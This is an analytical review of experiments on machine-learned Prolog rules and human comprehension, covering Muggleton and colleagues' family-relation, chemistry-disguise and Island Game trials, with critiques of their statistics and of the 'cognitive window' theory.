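- The facts and rules used real names, such as "father", "mother" and "john", or meaningless ones, such as `q1`, `q2` and `ab`.
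- The program did or did not include an extra predicate, `p1`, that meant "parent".
- The students had to suggest a name for the relation either before or after they answered questions about it.

Each student saw the same kind of names and had the same order of tasks throughout, but two of their four programs included the extra predicate. There were seven questions on each relation. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, the later paper in which Muggleton and colleagues reported the experiment again, prints the seven for grandparent. Five ask whether the relation holds between two people, for example `p(john,sam)`. The other two ask who could fill a gap, as in `p(X,bob)`. The page with the first question showed the facts and rules again, so the test was easier than the definition of comprehension requires.

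The table gives the main scores, out of seven. A program's length is the number of predicate occurrences in its rules. The last column is the average of the group means that Schmid and colleagues report, weighted by the number of students, and includes the few students who gave no name.

| Relation | Length without / with the extra predicate | Students who named it correctly | Their mean score | Mean score with a wrong name | Mean score of all 78 |
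|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6 / 7 | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 | 5.7 |
| Grandparent | 12 / 7 | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 | 5.9 |
| Great-grandparent | 32 / 8 | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 | 6.2 |
| Ancestor | 10 / 9 | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 | 4.2 |

Program length is a poor guide to difficulty here. Without the extra predicate, the great-grandparent program was by far the longest, yet students scored highest on that relation. Its eight rules are repetitive, and a reader who sees the pattern hardly needs to read them all. The ancestor program was short but recursive, and students scored about two points lower on it. To apply it, a reader has to find someone's child, ask the same question about that child, and keep track of how far the search has gone. Every student also worked through the relations in the order of the table, so practice could have raised the great-grandparent scores, and tiredness could have lowered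 the ancestor scores.

The researchers expected the extra predicate to help most with great-grandparents, where it shortens the program from 32 predicates to 8. They found only a marginal benefit, of about 1.6 points (p = 0.09), and only among students who had meaningless names and answered the questions before naming the relation. This is weak evidence, because the names and the order of tasks divided the students into four groups, and if the predicate had no effect, there would be roughly a 31 per cent chance of a result this strong in at least one of them. Each group had only about twenty students, about half of whom saw the extra predicate, so a real but modest benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.

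Scores were higher with real names on all four relations, but the difference was statistically significant only for grandfather, at about 1.6 points (p = 0.03). It was marginal for great-grandparent (p = 0.07).

Unfortunately, the grandfather programs contain a mistake, at least as both papers print them. Without the extra predicate, the rules correctly define X as Y's grandfather if X is the father of one of Y's parents. With it, the main rule is:

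```
p(X,Y) :- p1(X,Z), father(Z,Y).
```

This makes X a parent of Y's father, not Y's grandfather. In the family tree, Alice is the mother of Ted, who is Bob's father, so the rule wrongly makes Alice Bob's grandfather. It fails for Jake and Ted, although Jake is Ted's grandfather through Alice. If the students saw the rule in this form, the error could help explain why only 28 of them named the relation correctly. It could also explain why the benefit of real names for grandfather differed by about 2.5 points depending on whether the program had the extra predicate. Without the grandfather results, the evidence for real names is one marginal difference and results that point the same way for the other three relations.

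A pilot study with 16 computer science students at Imperial College London suggests that the benefit also depends on expertise. These students knew Prolog well, and 13 of them answered every question correctly. Neither real names nor the extra predicate helped them, since they had almost no room to improve.

### Does a name help people solve the problem?

Students who named a relation correctly scored between 1 and 2.7 points higher than those who named it wrongly, and the difference was significant for all four relations. One explanation is that a student who realises that `p` means grandparent can answer from what she already knows about grandparents, without tracing the rules. Notes that some of the Imperial students made on their question sheets support this. They wrote down names for the predicates before working out the answers, although nobody had asked them to.

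But solving the problem may have helped students name `p`, because someone who has correctly worked out seven cases of it has a good idea of what it means. Ability could also explain both results, because students who are good at Prolog will tend to answer and name correctly.

The experiment offers some evidence on this, because the researchers chose which students had to think of a name before answering. Those students generally did not score higher, which surprised the researchers. This is evidence against the idea that asking for a name helps a lot, but having the right name could still help, since many students who had to suggest one got it wrong. A better test would tell half of the students, chosen at random, what `p` means.

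Even that test would be weak evidence about programs that contain new concepts. Schmid and colleagues point out that their students already knew all four relations. A reader can recognise "grandparent" behind a meaningless symbol, but if a machine discovers a concept that nobody has thought of before, the reader has to learn it from its definition. This case matters most for Michie's hope that machines could teach people what they had learned.

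The time students take over a problem is easy to record, but it is a poor substitute for a comprehension score. Students who took longer tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.38, so differences in time account for only about 14 per cent of the variation in scores. Schmid and colleagues suggest using time to decide when to help. If a user is slow to name a predicate, the learner could show some examples of it, such as pairs of people in the tree for whom it holds.

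Other research gives more reason to doubt that new predicates always make an explanation easier. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) varied the length of explanations and the number of new concepts in them. Extra length added around 10 seconds to the time people needed to answer correctly, and new concepts added around 20. People were also slower when an explanation defined a new concept explicitly than when it left the concept implicit within a line. An earlier version of the study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), found that such changes affected accuracy much less than response time. Ultra-strong machine learning measures comprehension by accuracy, so an explanation that takes longer to use may still teach just as well if people have enough time.

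A new predicate probably requires some effort from readers because they have to learn its definition and remember it while they read the other rules. The effort is more likely to be worthwhile if the program uses the predicate often. The great-grandparent program uses "parent" three times in its main rule, but the grandfather program uses it only once and becomes slightly longer as a result.

Language models can now supply better names. In *ADVENT*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) had them propose new predicates with descriptive names such as `same_color`. Their system runs each definition in Prolog on a few examples, and the language model uses the results to improve the definition. The tasks were nine types of poker hand, which the researchers disguised as trains with different loads so that the models would not recognise the game. An ordinary ILP learner that could not invent predicates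 learned none of the nine when it had to treat the cards as an unordered set. With predicates from the language models, 58 per cent of attempts produced the correct rule, and adding the Prolog checks raised this to 80 per cent.

These percentages measure how many rules are correct, not whether the names help people. The Prolog checks test only what a definition does, not whether its name is accurate. If a language model wrote a predicate that compared shapes and called it `same_color`, the predicate could still separate the examples perfectly. A reader who relied on the name would apply a correct rule wrongly, which would be less likely with a meaningless name like `inv_1`.

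## Comparing people taught by a program with people who saw only examples

A program that produces readable rules meets Michie's strong criterion, but showing that it meets the ultra-strong one requires comparing people who read the rules with people who saw only the examples. Muggleton, Schmid and their colleagues made that comparison in December 2016, again with cognitive science students at Osnabrück, and published it in 2018 in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. They call the result the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning, and King still cites the experiment as having demonstrated it.

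### A family tree disguised as chemistry

The researchers needed a relation that the students wouldn't recognise at once, so they took the family tree from their earlier experiment and replaced its seventeen people with substances called `aa` to `aq`. Fatherhood and motherhood became two chemical reactions, `q1` and `q2`. The fact `q1(ab,ac)`, which used to mean that Jake was Alice's father, now meant that reaction `q1` turns substance `ab` into substance `ac`. The students had to imagine that they worked in a laboratory and had observed 21 such reactions.

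"Grandparent" became "exothermic", which the instructions defined as a reaction, or chain of reactions, that releases energy as light or heat. The manuscript by Muggleton and colleagues shows that the students saw test results for ten pairs of substances. They did not see the second and fourth columns below, which trace each pair through the list of reactions.

| Exothermic | Link between the two | Not exothermic | Link between the two |
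|---|---|---|---|
| `ac`, `an` | `q2`, then `q1` | `aa`, `ab` | No chain (two parents of one child) |
| `aa`, `al` | `q2`, then `q1` | `ad`, `ai` | One reaction |
| `ab`, `ag` | `q1`, then `q2` | `aj`, `ap` | One reaction |
| `ae`, `ap` | `q1`, then `q1` | `ab`, `aq` | Three reactions |
| `aa`, `ag` | `q2`, then `q2` | `an`, `ac` | Two reactions, in the wrong direction |

The examples are well chosen. The exothermic pairs cover all four combinations of the two reactions, and the others rule out chains that are too short, too long or backwards. Metagol produced four rules, shown here with clearer variable names:

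```
exothermic(Start,End) :- q1(Start,Middle), q1(Middle,End).
exothermic(Start,End) :- q1(Start,Middle), q2(Middle,End).
exothermic(Start,End) :- q2(Start,Middle), q2(Middle,End).
exothermic(Start,End) :- q2(Start,Middle), q1(Middle,End).
```

In English, a pair is exothermic if a chain of two reactions, of either kind, leads from the first substance to the second. To check `ad` and `an`, a reader finds that `ad` turns into `ag`, and then that `ag` turns into `an`. Metagol can state the same relation in three rules if it invents a predicate for "parent". It probably had only the chain template, which can't define "parent", so four rules was the minimum.

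The chemistry story used to disguise the relation contradicts real chemistry. Under its rules, every chain of two reactions is exothermic but no single reaction is, yet two steps that each release no energy can't release any together. A student who reasoned from school chemistry would have been misled, so the disguise may have made the relation harder to find than meaningless symbols alone would have.

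### One student found the rule

The 43 students had a good background in Prolog and logic but had not studied ILP. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. The trial took about 20 minutes, and students did it on their own computers during a lecture. Everyone began with a practice problem about toy blocks.

One group of 22 students then saw the reactions and the test results without the rules. The researchers asked them to describe what made a pair exothermic, in Prolog or in ordinary language, and gave them seven questions about other pairs. They then saw Metagol's rules and answered a second set of questions with the same structure. The other 21 students first did an unrelated task meant to take similar time and effort, then saw the rules and answered the questions once.

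Thirteen of the 22 tried to write a rule, and one got it right. Some of the wrong rules were too narrow. One student wrote only the last of Metagol's four lines, `q2` followed by `q1`, which accounts for two of the five exothermic pairs. Another defined the pairs that are not exothermic and counted everything else as exothermic. That definition excludes the two single reactions and the pair with no chain, but wrongly includes the chain of three and the backwards pair.

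The researchers excluded the successful student from the scores, leaving 21 students in each group. The table shows mean scores out of 7, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Group | After examples only | After seeing the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to find the rule first | 1.76 (2.07) | 5.24 (1.92) |
| Saw the rules at once | Not tested | 4.33 (2.39) |

### Separating teaching from practice

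The statistical test that Muggleton and colleagues report in support of ultra-strong learning compares the first group's scores before and after the students saw the rules. The mean rose by 3.48 points, a gain unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). But by then these students had also spent longer with the reactions, tried to work out the relation and answered seven similar questions, so the gain combines the effect of the rules with the effect of practice.

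A cleaner comparison is between the students who saw the rules right away, who averaged 4.33, and those who had seen only examples, who averaged 1.76. Both groups were answering the questions for the first time, and students were assigned to them at random. Michie's criterion also calls for this comparison. The paper doesn't test it, so the following figures were calculated for this report from the paper's means and standard deviations.

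The difference is 2.57 points out of 7, which as a proportion is an explanatory effect of about +0.37. The pooled standard deviation, a combined measure of how widely scores vary within the two groups, is

```
√((2.07² + 2.39²) / 2) ≈ 2.24
```

The difference of 2.57 points is about 1.15 times the standard deviation of 2.24, which is a large effect for a teaching experiment. The standard error of the difference is about 0.69, so the plausible range is about 1.2 to 4.0 points. The groups were small and the size of the effect is uncertain, but a difference this big would rarely arise by chance.

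Excluding the student who found the rule from examples biases the comparison in favour of the group shown the rules. That group may have included someone equally quick, but nobody in it had the chance to find the rule unaided, so nobody was removed. The excluded student scored 7 on both tests. Including that score raises the mean after examples from 1.76 to (21 × 1.76 + 7) / 22, or about 2.0. The effect shrinks but is still about 1.0 standard deviation, so the exclusion doesn't explain the result.

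Students who had first struggled with the examples averaged 5.24 with the rules, compared with 4.33 for students who had not. This difference makes up the remaining 0.91 points of the before-and-after gain, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.119). The researchers had predicted no difference and count this result as support, but the support is weak because a comparison of groups of 21 could easily fail to detect a real difference of this size. The data are consistent with anything from a slight disadvantage to a benefit of more than two points from seeing the examples first. Testing a third group twice without ever showing them the rules would have measured the effect of practice directly.

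### "Don't know" and blind guessing

The students who had seen only examples scored 1.76, which is surprisingly low and well below what random guessing would give. The questionnaire followed the one for the grandparent relation, which has five true-or-false questions and two questions with four possible answers each. Guessing at random on every question would average 5 × ½ + 2 × ¼ = 3 points. Each question also has a "don't know" box, which many of these students must have ticked.

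The effect looks larger because some students ticked "don't know" instead of guessing. If everyone in the first group had guessed when unsure, their mean would have been at least about 3, and the gap would have shrunk to roughly 1.3 points, plus whatever the other group gained by guessing too. The rules clearly made students more willing and able to answer, but it is harder to tell from these scores how much more they understood.

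In the family-relations experiment in April, Schmid and colleagues excluded anyone who answered "don't know" to more than half of the questions. The December analysis left out only the successful student. Applying the April rule in December would probably have removed many of the lowest scores in the examples-only condition, so the comparison depends heavily on how the analysis treats people who give up. Excluding them would have been a mistake in this trial, because being unable to answer is a legitimate result of studying examples.

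### Did the rules stay on the screen?

The comprehension measure requires the program to be out of sight during the test. Muggleton and colleagues don't say whether the rules disappeared before the questions in the December experiment. They describe the condition in which students saw the rules at once as analogous to the April experiment, which showed the program again on the same page as the first question. The rules were therefore probably visible for at least part of the December test.

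The list of reactions must also have stayed in view, because the questions can't be answered without it and nobody could memorise 21 facts about substances with two-letter names in a few minutes. That much is reasonable, since even a doctor who has learned a diagnostic rule needs to see the patient's results.

If the rules stayed in view and the first group could also look back at its examples, the comparison was still fair, but it measured the value of having the rules to refer to. The trial also had no later test. Repeating it with the rules hidden would be easy. The effect might well persist, since the relation can be remembered as "two steps, either kind", at least by students who had noticed that this is all the four lines mean.

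The questions were also less new than the measure requires, because they concerned the same seventeen substances and reactions as the examples. If the researchers carried the grandparent questions over pair by pair, one of the seven asked about `ae` and `ap`, whose result was already in the list of examples. The overlap would have helped both groups, so it can't account for the difference between them. But the trial didn't test whether students could use the rules on a new set of reactions.

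### Students who could read Prolog

The rules were in Prolog, which every participant could read. Someone who had never seen Prolog would find four lines of `q1` and `q2` almost as hard to understand as the examples, and the effect might disappear. The computer science students in the Imperial College pilot got nearly everything right on the family relations, so experts like them might do very well with these rules, but they might also work out the rules without help more often. Schmid and colleagues had already suggested that people new to Prolog might show stronger or different effects.

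When the 2018 paper appeared, its researchers were running another experiment in which people with no training in logic or programming saw the problems translated into ordinary language. This is closer to most of the uses Michie had in mind. It also tests the translation, whose quality affects the score along with the quality of the rules.

The harder test King proposes for machines that do science is whether scientists can use a machine's discovery to make predictions, design experiments or solve problems that they couldn't before. The December trial tested prediction on a small scale in an imaginary laboratory, with students instead of scientists.

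### Hard to find but easy to apply

Muggleton and colleagues conclude that some relational concepts are hard for people to work out from examples but easy to understand once stated. Ultra-strong learning is possible only for these concepts. If people can find a concept themselves, as with grandparents in an ordinary family tree, their unaided score is already high and leaves little room for improvement. If they can't apply a concept even when they have it in writing, as the chess master couldn't with Quinlan's tree, the explanation doesn't help.

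The chemistry relation shows why a rule can be much harder to find than to apply. Someone who has the rule needs to look up two reactions, but someone without it has to guess that the answer lies in chains, find the connecting substance for each pair in an unsorted list, and realise that the difference between `q1` and `q2`, the most obvious feature of the data, is irrelevant. By the formula that Ai and colleagues use for the size of Metagol's search, four rules built from one chain template and three predicates allow up to 27⁴, or about 530,000, programs. A computer can work through such a search systematically, but a student in a lecture tries only a few ideas.

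There is good but limited evidence that the concept is hard to find. Only one of the 22 students found it, but nine didn't write down any rule, and the whole session lasted about 20 minutes. With an hour, a pencil and more motivation, more of them would probably have drawn the reactions as a diagram and seen the pattern. The evidence shows only that the concept is hard to find in a few minutes, not that people can't find it.

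The claim that the definition is easy to apply has less support. The paper's abstract states that participants could apply it correctly, but students who saw the rules from the start got only 62 per cent of the questions right, and those who tried the examples first got 75 per cent. On the original grandparent questionnaire, four of the five true-or-false answers are "true". If the chemistry version kept that pattern, a student who ticked "true" all five times would have scored 4 points without understanding anything, close to the 4.33 that students scored with the rules. The wide spread of scores suggests that some students mastered the rules and others did not.

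One relation is enough to show that such concepts exist, at least for people who read Prolog, but not how common they are. The researchers chose a relation that they expected to be too hard to find and knew to be short once stated. That is sensible for a first demonstration, but it rules out any estimate of how often a learned program would help. Muggleton (2024), in the lecture slides *Inductive Programming*, sums up the result as "Machines can teach Humans unfamiliar concepts". The students were unfamiliar with the reactions, but, as in the family-relations experiment, they already knew the underlying concept.

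Muggleton and colleagues note that the benefit depends on the machine having learned effectively. In this trial the data contained no errors, and Metagol recovered the relation exactly. Suppose it had instead stopped after one rule and printed only `q2` followed by `q1`, as one student did. Readers who trusted that rule and applied it perfectly to the grandparent questions, translated into chemistry, would have got two of the seven right. They would have scored about the same as students who had seen no rule, but with much more confidence in their answers.

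## Predicting whether a program will help or harm

Even a complete and correct rule can mislead people who take in only part of it. Ai and colleagues tried to predict from the rule itself when this will happen. They proposed that a learned program helps people only if it falls within a cognitive window, meaning that it is small enough to learn in a short time and easy enough to apply in the head. If applying it takes too much mental effort, they expect no benefit. If it is too large, they expect people who study an explanation of it to do worse than people who learn from the examples alone.

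In slides about the work, Ai and colleagues trace the cognitive window to Michie's human window, the balance between what a program stores and what it computes. ILP researchers Bain and Muggleton had already used a rough version in 1995, when they learned rules for chess endings and allowed each predicate at most 7 ± 2 rules, based on the psychologist George Miller's estimate of how many items short-term memory can hold. The cognitive window replaces this rule of thumb with two formulas, one for the size of a program and one for how much work it takes to run.

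### How many rules a person can take in

The size limit reuses the formula for the number of programs that Metagol might have to search, given m templates with up to j conditions, p predicates and n rules:

```
B = m^n × p^((1+j)n)
```

A rule has up to 1 + j blanks, one for its conclusion and j for its conditions, so there are at most m × p^(1+j) ways to write it. There are at most (m × p^(1+j))^n ways to write n rules.

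Ai and colleagues take n to be the largest number of rules that everyone in a particular group can comprehend, so B is the number of candidate programs that the group can handle. They predict that a learned program will have a negative explanatory effect if it belongs to a set of more than B candidates.

For noughts and crosses they count four templates, at most two conditions per rule, and two primitives, "move" and "number_of_pairs". This allows 4 × 2³ = 32 ways to write one rule, and the total grows quickly with more rules:

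| Number of rules | Candidate programs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32 |
| 2 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 1,048,576 |
| 7 | 34,359,738,368 |

The formula assumes that people learn a concept much as Metagol does, by searching through possible rules and discarding those that don't fit the examples. That is a reasonable description of someone working alone, but someone who is given the rule doesn't need to search for it. Teaching helped in the chemistry trial partly because the search was large. A larger search should make an explanation more valuable, if people can understand the explanation.

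The formula makes more sense as a measure of how much there is to absorb. But with m, p and j fixed, a program exceeds the limit exactly when it has more than n rules, so counting the rules would work just as well. The formula would be more useful than a count only for comparing programs built from different templates or primitives, and the trials didn't include such a comparison.

### The cost of applying a rule

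The second formula counts the symbols that a person would have to process while running the program mentally. A variable counts as 1, and so does a final result of true or false. A constant counts as its number of characters. A statement counts as 1 for its predicate plus the total for everything inside the brackets. A noughts-and-crosses position therefore counts as 10, with 1 for the predicate `b` (for "board") and 9 for the squares.

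Ai and colleagues work through a single move from this position, with X to play:

```
X X O
. X .
O . O
```

The program starts with the query `move(board, S)`, to find a position S that X can reach. It finds one in which X has taken the bottom middle square, and ends with "true".

| Step | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Question: `move(board, S)` | 1 + 10 + 1 | 12 |
| Answer: `move(board, new board)` | 1 + 10 + 10 | 21 |
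| Verdict: true | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 34 |

This move happens to win the game by completing the middle column, but any other legal move would cost the same.

To interpret a cost of 34, Ai and colleagues compare it with the cost of the program that solves the same task using the fewest primitives, which they treat as the cost of solving the problem directly. For noughts and crosses, that program is MIGO's, which doesn't count pairs. They predict that teaching MIPlain's rule will bring no benefit if its cost is at least as high as that of MIGO's program.

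The two programs have the same rule for a win in one move, which is to make a winning move, so their costs are equal. For a win in two, MIPlain's cost is lower. In the earlier position, X held two opposite corners and could win by taking the bottom left corner. Checking that move with MIPlain's rule takes two statements about pairs, each with a cost of 1 + 10 + 1 + 1 = 13, for a total of 26. MIGO's rule requires checking all four of O's replies, and the four statements describing them have a total cost of 4 × 21 = 84, not including the search for X's answers.

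The comparison agrees with common sense here, but the measure has gaps. It adds up every symbol processed from start to finish and ignores the limit on how much a person can hold in working memory at one time. A person may work slowly but easily through a long calculation in small steps, yet be unable to do a short one that has to be done all at once. The measure also ignores the work inside a primitive. It gives counting X's pairs a score of 13, though a person has to look along all eight lines of the board to do it.

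Both limits describe when teaching should fail. A program within the window may help people, but Ai and colleagues don't claim that it must.

### Disguising noughts and crosses

Ai and colleagues first ran three trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, using undergraduates at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school, and people recruited on Mechanical Turk. No group showed a consistent explanatory effect. The researchers suggested two plausible reasons, but only after seeing the results. Most adults may already have known the game too well to improve much, and the pupils may have had limited attention and found the explanations overwhelming.

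The researchers then designed the Island Game, which is isomorphic to noughts and crosses, meaning that every position and move in it corresponds to one in noughts and crosses. The game has nine territories, three on each of three islands, and each territory has one or more resources, such as water or fish. Two players, Blue and Orange, take turns occupying a territory. A player wins by holding all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource.

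The correspondence is easy to see if the islands stand for the rows. The three columns and two diagonals then become five resources. Here the letters A, B and C mark the columns, and D and E mark the diagonals:

```
Island 1:   A D     B       C E
Island 2:   A       B D E   C
Island 3:   A E     B       C D
```

The centre square belongs to one column and both diagonals, so it has three resources. On the screen, the territories can appear in any arrangement, which hides the lines. Psychologists have found that people can solve a new problem by analogy with an old one if they notice the similarity, but they often fail to notice it when the two problems look different. The Island Game relies on that failure. It is also a better disguise than the chemistry story, because nothing participants know about islands contradicts the rules.

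However, the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses, exposes a weakness in the theory. Both formulas give the two games the same values, because the program and the number of symbols are the same. Yet Ai and colleagues designed the Island Game to be harder, and it produced effects that the ordinary game hadn't. Neither formula includes what players already know or how easily they can see a pattern, and both clearly matter a great deal.

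### Fifteen questions, nine lessons and fifteen more questions

Participants played Blue. They read the rules, played a practice game against a computer that moved at random, and answered 15 questions. Each question showed a position and asked for the best move. Blue could win in one move in five of the positions, in two moves in another five, and in three moves in the rest.

Participants then worked through nine training items, choosing between two moves in each and learning which was right. The machine-taught group also saw an explanation. Everyone then answered 15 rotated and reflected versions of the first questions. The researchers kept the tests short so that a session would fit into an hour.

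Both groups also learned what a pair is, which in the Island Game means two of the three territories needed for a win, with the third still free. The self-learning group therefore had the concept that keeps MIPlain's rules short, and lacked only the advice on how to use it. This makes the comparison stricter than if only the taught group had known about pairs.

The researchers translated MIPlain's rules into explanations, with manual adjustments, and attached them to the training positions as short comments and pictures. For a win in three, the explanation was a series of boards. Blue gained one pair on the first, and the opponent blocked it on the second. The comment on the last board was "You obtain 2 pairs (Water, Fish) and opponent has no pair". Beside these boards, participants saw the wrong move and its consequences, with a comment that Blue did not have enough pairs.

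These comments described particular positions, so players still had to work out the general rule from a few cases. If they failed, the rule might have been too long, or the comments might not have made it clear. Translation by hand also takes expert effort in every new domain and doesn't scale to more complex programs, according to *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*.

### Better at winning in two moves, worse at winning in three

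Ninety people on Mechanical Turk took part. The main analysis covers 58 of them, 29 in each group, whose scores before training were within one standard deviation of the mean. The researchers wanted to exclude people who had little room to improve and people who were struggling with the screen. Selecting people by their scores before training doesn't in itself favour either group.

The results, set beside the predictions, were:

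| Task | Rules in MIPlain's program | Cheaper to run than MIGO's? | Prediction | Result for the taught group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win in one | 1 | No, the same | No benefit | No clear difference from self-learning |
| Win in two | 2 | Yes | Benefit possible | Higher scores than self-learning (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three | 7, including the 2 for winning in two | Yes | Harm | Scores fell after training (p = 0.005) |

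Each row is weaker evidence than it looks, although Ai and colleagues count both of their hypotheses about the window as confirmed.

The benefit for wins in two is the best evidence because it comes from directly comparing the two groups after training. But with three tasks tested, chance would produce at least one p-value of 0.028 or lower about 8 per cent of the time. The three earlier trials had also given the explanations a chance to show an effect. In the researchers' favour, their theory allowed a benefit on only this one of the three tasks.

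The result for wins in one is inconclusive. With two groups of 29, the trial had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about three quarters of a standard deviation or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. If there was no benefit, the reason is probably that the rule for winning in one tells players to make a winning move, which they already know from the rules of the game. This explanation is simpler than the one based on the cost formula.

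The trial also never tested a rule that takes more work to run than solving the problem directly. It didn't teach anyone MIGO's rules, although the most interesting claim behind the limit on this work is that MIPlain's less demanding rules are better for teaching. The trial could have tested this on a single task by teaching one group to win in two moves by counting pairs and another to do so by MIGO's look-ahead. Instead, the rules differed in length and the tasks differed in difficulty, so the effects of length and difficulty can't be separated.

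A second sample, of 13 students on a cognitive systems course at the University of Bamberg, adds little evidence. Several participants left during the experiment, and the score analysis compares seven taught students with two who learned alone. Scores in the taught group varied widely and showed no significant change.

### Where the size limit came from

Ai and colleagues judged seven rules to be too many by estimating, from the same trial, how many people can manage. After the test, 30 of the online participants and all 13 students explained six of their own moves in writing. The program for winning in three contains four conditions about pairs, and the researchers counted how many of these each answer covered. Online participants rarely covered more than one, and students rarely more than two. The researchers converted these counts into limits of two rules for the online participants and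 four for the students.

The researchers estimated the limit after the training, from people in the same samples whose scores it was supposed to explain, so it isn't a prediction in the ordinary sense. The limit is also imprecise. A poster about the trial by Ai and colleagues gives a maximum of four rules for the online participants, while the paper gives two. The program for winning in two has two rules and the program for winning in three has seven, so any limit from two to six would lead to the same verdict. In terms of B, that range is from about a thousand to about a billion candidate programs.

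Written answers are also a doubtful way to find out what people have learned. Someone paid for a short online task has little reason to write out a four-part strategy, and many people can play better than they can explain. The researchers graded each answer about wins in two from 0 to 4 and counted 3 or 4 as high quality, which required an unambiguous answer that covered all the elements of the rule in the right order. Only 2 of 37 answers from the taught online group reached this standard, against 1 of 33 from the self-learning group, even though teaching had apparently improved the taught group's moves.

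The chemistry trial is a rough outside check on the limits. Its students benefited from four rules drawn from about 530,000 candidates, which is within the limit for the Bamberg students but far beyond the limit for the online participants. This is consistent with the theory, since the limit is supposed to vary between groups and the chemistry students could read Prolog. But if every group has its own limit, and the only way to find it is to run the trial, no one can use the formula to predict whether a program will harm its readers.

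### Worse than before, or worse than self-learning?

The claim of harm depends on what the p-value of 0.005 compares. For wins in two, Ai and colleagues say plainly that the taught group did better than the self-learning group after training. For wins in three, they write that the two groups started at the same level but that the taught group's performance "reduced after receiving explanations". This most naturally means that the taught group did worse than it had before. They don't name the statistical test.

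The paper's abstract instead claims that people taught with too complex a program did significantly worse than people who learned unaided. A negative explanatory effect requires this second comparison. If the taught group fell from, say, 60 per cent to 45 per cent while the unaided group stayed at 60, the explanations did harm. If both groups fell to 45 per cent, the explanations had no effect, and the participants may have been tired.

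Some figures in the paper do compare the two groups after training. They cover only the moves that participants explained in writing, which the researchers chose with a preference for wrong and hesitant moves. Converted from percentages back into numbers of correct moves, they are:

| Sample and task | Self-learning | Machine-taught |
|---|---|---|
| Online, win in two | 14 of 33 (42%) | 19 of 37 (51%) |
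| Online, win in three | 15 of 29 (52%) | 14 of 29 (48%) |
| Students, win in two | 7 of 9 (78%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Students, win in three | 6 of 9 (67%) | 14 of 19 (74%) |

The online groups differ by one move on wins in three. Among the students the pattern is reversed, with the taught group behind on wins in two and ahead on wins in three. These numbers are small, and because of how the researchers chose the moves, they can't be used in place of the full scores, so they don't refute the claim of harm. But they don't look like the result of a strongly harmful explanation. The researchers offer their raw data on request, and comparing the two groups' full scores on wins in three would settle whether the explanation did harm.

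So far, there is reasonable evidence that the taught group got worse at winning in three, but much weaker evidence that the explanations left people worse off than learning alone would have.

### Half-learned rules, tiredness or distraction

Ai and colleagues think the explanations did harm because people learned only part of a long rule. A theory of harm needs a mechanism like this, because if a rule is simply too long to learn, people could ignore it and play as they would have anyway, and the explanations would have no effect.

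Part of a rule isn't necessarily worse than nothing, though. Consider this position in noughts and crosses, with X to move:

```
X O .
. . .
. . .
```

Suppose a player remembers only the first step of MIPlain's rule for winning in three, which is to make a pair. Four moves do this. Taking the centre, middle left or bottom left square wins. If X takes the bottom right corner, O blocks the pair in the centre and gains a pair in the middle column, which X has to respond to, and the game is drawn with correct play. A player who picks at random among the four pair-making moves therefore has a three in four chance of choosing a winning move, compared with three in seven when picking among all the empty squares.

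Here the half-learned rule is better than guessing. It would harm only players who could have done better by looking ahead but stopped doing so because the explanation drew their attention to pairs. That could well happen, but it is a more specific claim than saying the rule was too long.

The written answers are some evidence against the researchers' explanation that knowing only part of the rule made people play worse. For wins in three, moves tended to be more accurate when the player's answer covered more of the program's conditions. If partial knowledge were harmful, players whose answers covered one condition should have made worse moves than players whose answers covered none. Differences in ability may hide the harm, however, since people who play well are also likely to explain well.

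Tiredness is a plausible alternative explanation. The taught group had more to read in a session of up to an hour, and tiredness would probably affect wins in three first because they require the longest look-ahead. General exhaustion can't fully explain the result, since the same people did well on wins in two. But a tired person may still be able to spot two pairs on a board while lacking the patience to follow a line of play for three moves. A third possibility is that the explanations for winning in two worked so well that players looked for two pairs even in positions where no single move could make them.

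The researchers recorded how long each answer took. The taught group's times on wins in three should have fallen if players had begun to rush, and risen if they were struggling to recall a long rule. The paper uses the times only to select hesitant moves for the written questions.

The paper does contain an idea for a more direct test. One participant could have won at once by completing an island, but instead took a territory that stopped Orange from completing another island. Ai and colleagues gave this move to Metagol, which produced a small program describing the player's strategy of blocking the opponent. If researchers did this for every player's moves on wins in three, they could see whether players were following a fragment of the taught rule, such as "make a pair", or no consistent rule. The paper presents this single case to illustrate future work on correcting learners' mistakes.

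### Later work on the window

No independent group seems to have tested the window directly. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) applied it to a trial in which people learned to merge and sort. In a 2023 doctoral thesis, *Effects of machine-learned logic theories on human comprehension in machine-human teaching*, Ai described the theoretical work on what programs and lesson orders help people as "preliminary", which is fair.

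Research on people's reliance on AI offers a partial parallel to the cost limit. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making (2022)* starts from the idea that an explanation may save people little effort if the task is already easy for them. In its first experiment, participants looked for the correct path through mazes of different lengths with help from an AI system, and some also saw highlighted explanations of its answer. The experiment tested how much people relied on the AI's answers, not whether they became better at solving mazes without it.

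*The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) reports a more closely related trial. Langer and Schmid had worked on the earlier trials with Ai. The new trial tested whether simplifying an explanation makes people better at classifying imaginary flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each kind of plant or fungus, participants saw two examples with an explanation of why they belonged to a category, such as flowers that have a scent. They then classified six new cases without help.

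The researchers gave one group the full explanations and simplified them for the other three through removal, clustering or both. Removal deleted details that made no difference to the answer, such as spiky leaves when every flower had them. Clustering merged details that had the same effect, so "water" became "water or mud". The paper gives the sample as 99 people, but the four group sizes add up to 97.

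Clustering improved accuracy compared with the full explanations (p = 0.009), but removal alone did not improve it significantly. Saribatur and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that the full explanations were already below a threshold of complexity, so shortening them brought no further benefit. We would expect this from the size limit, but the interpretation was made after the fact, and the removal-only group had just 15 members.

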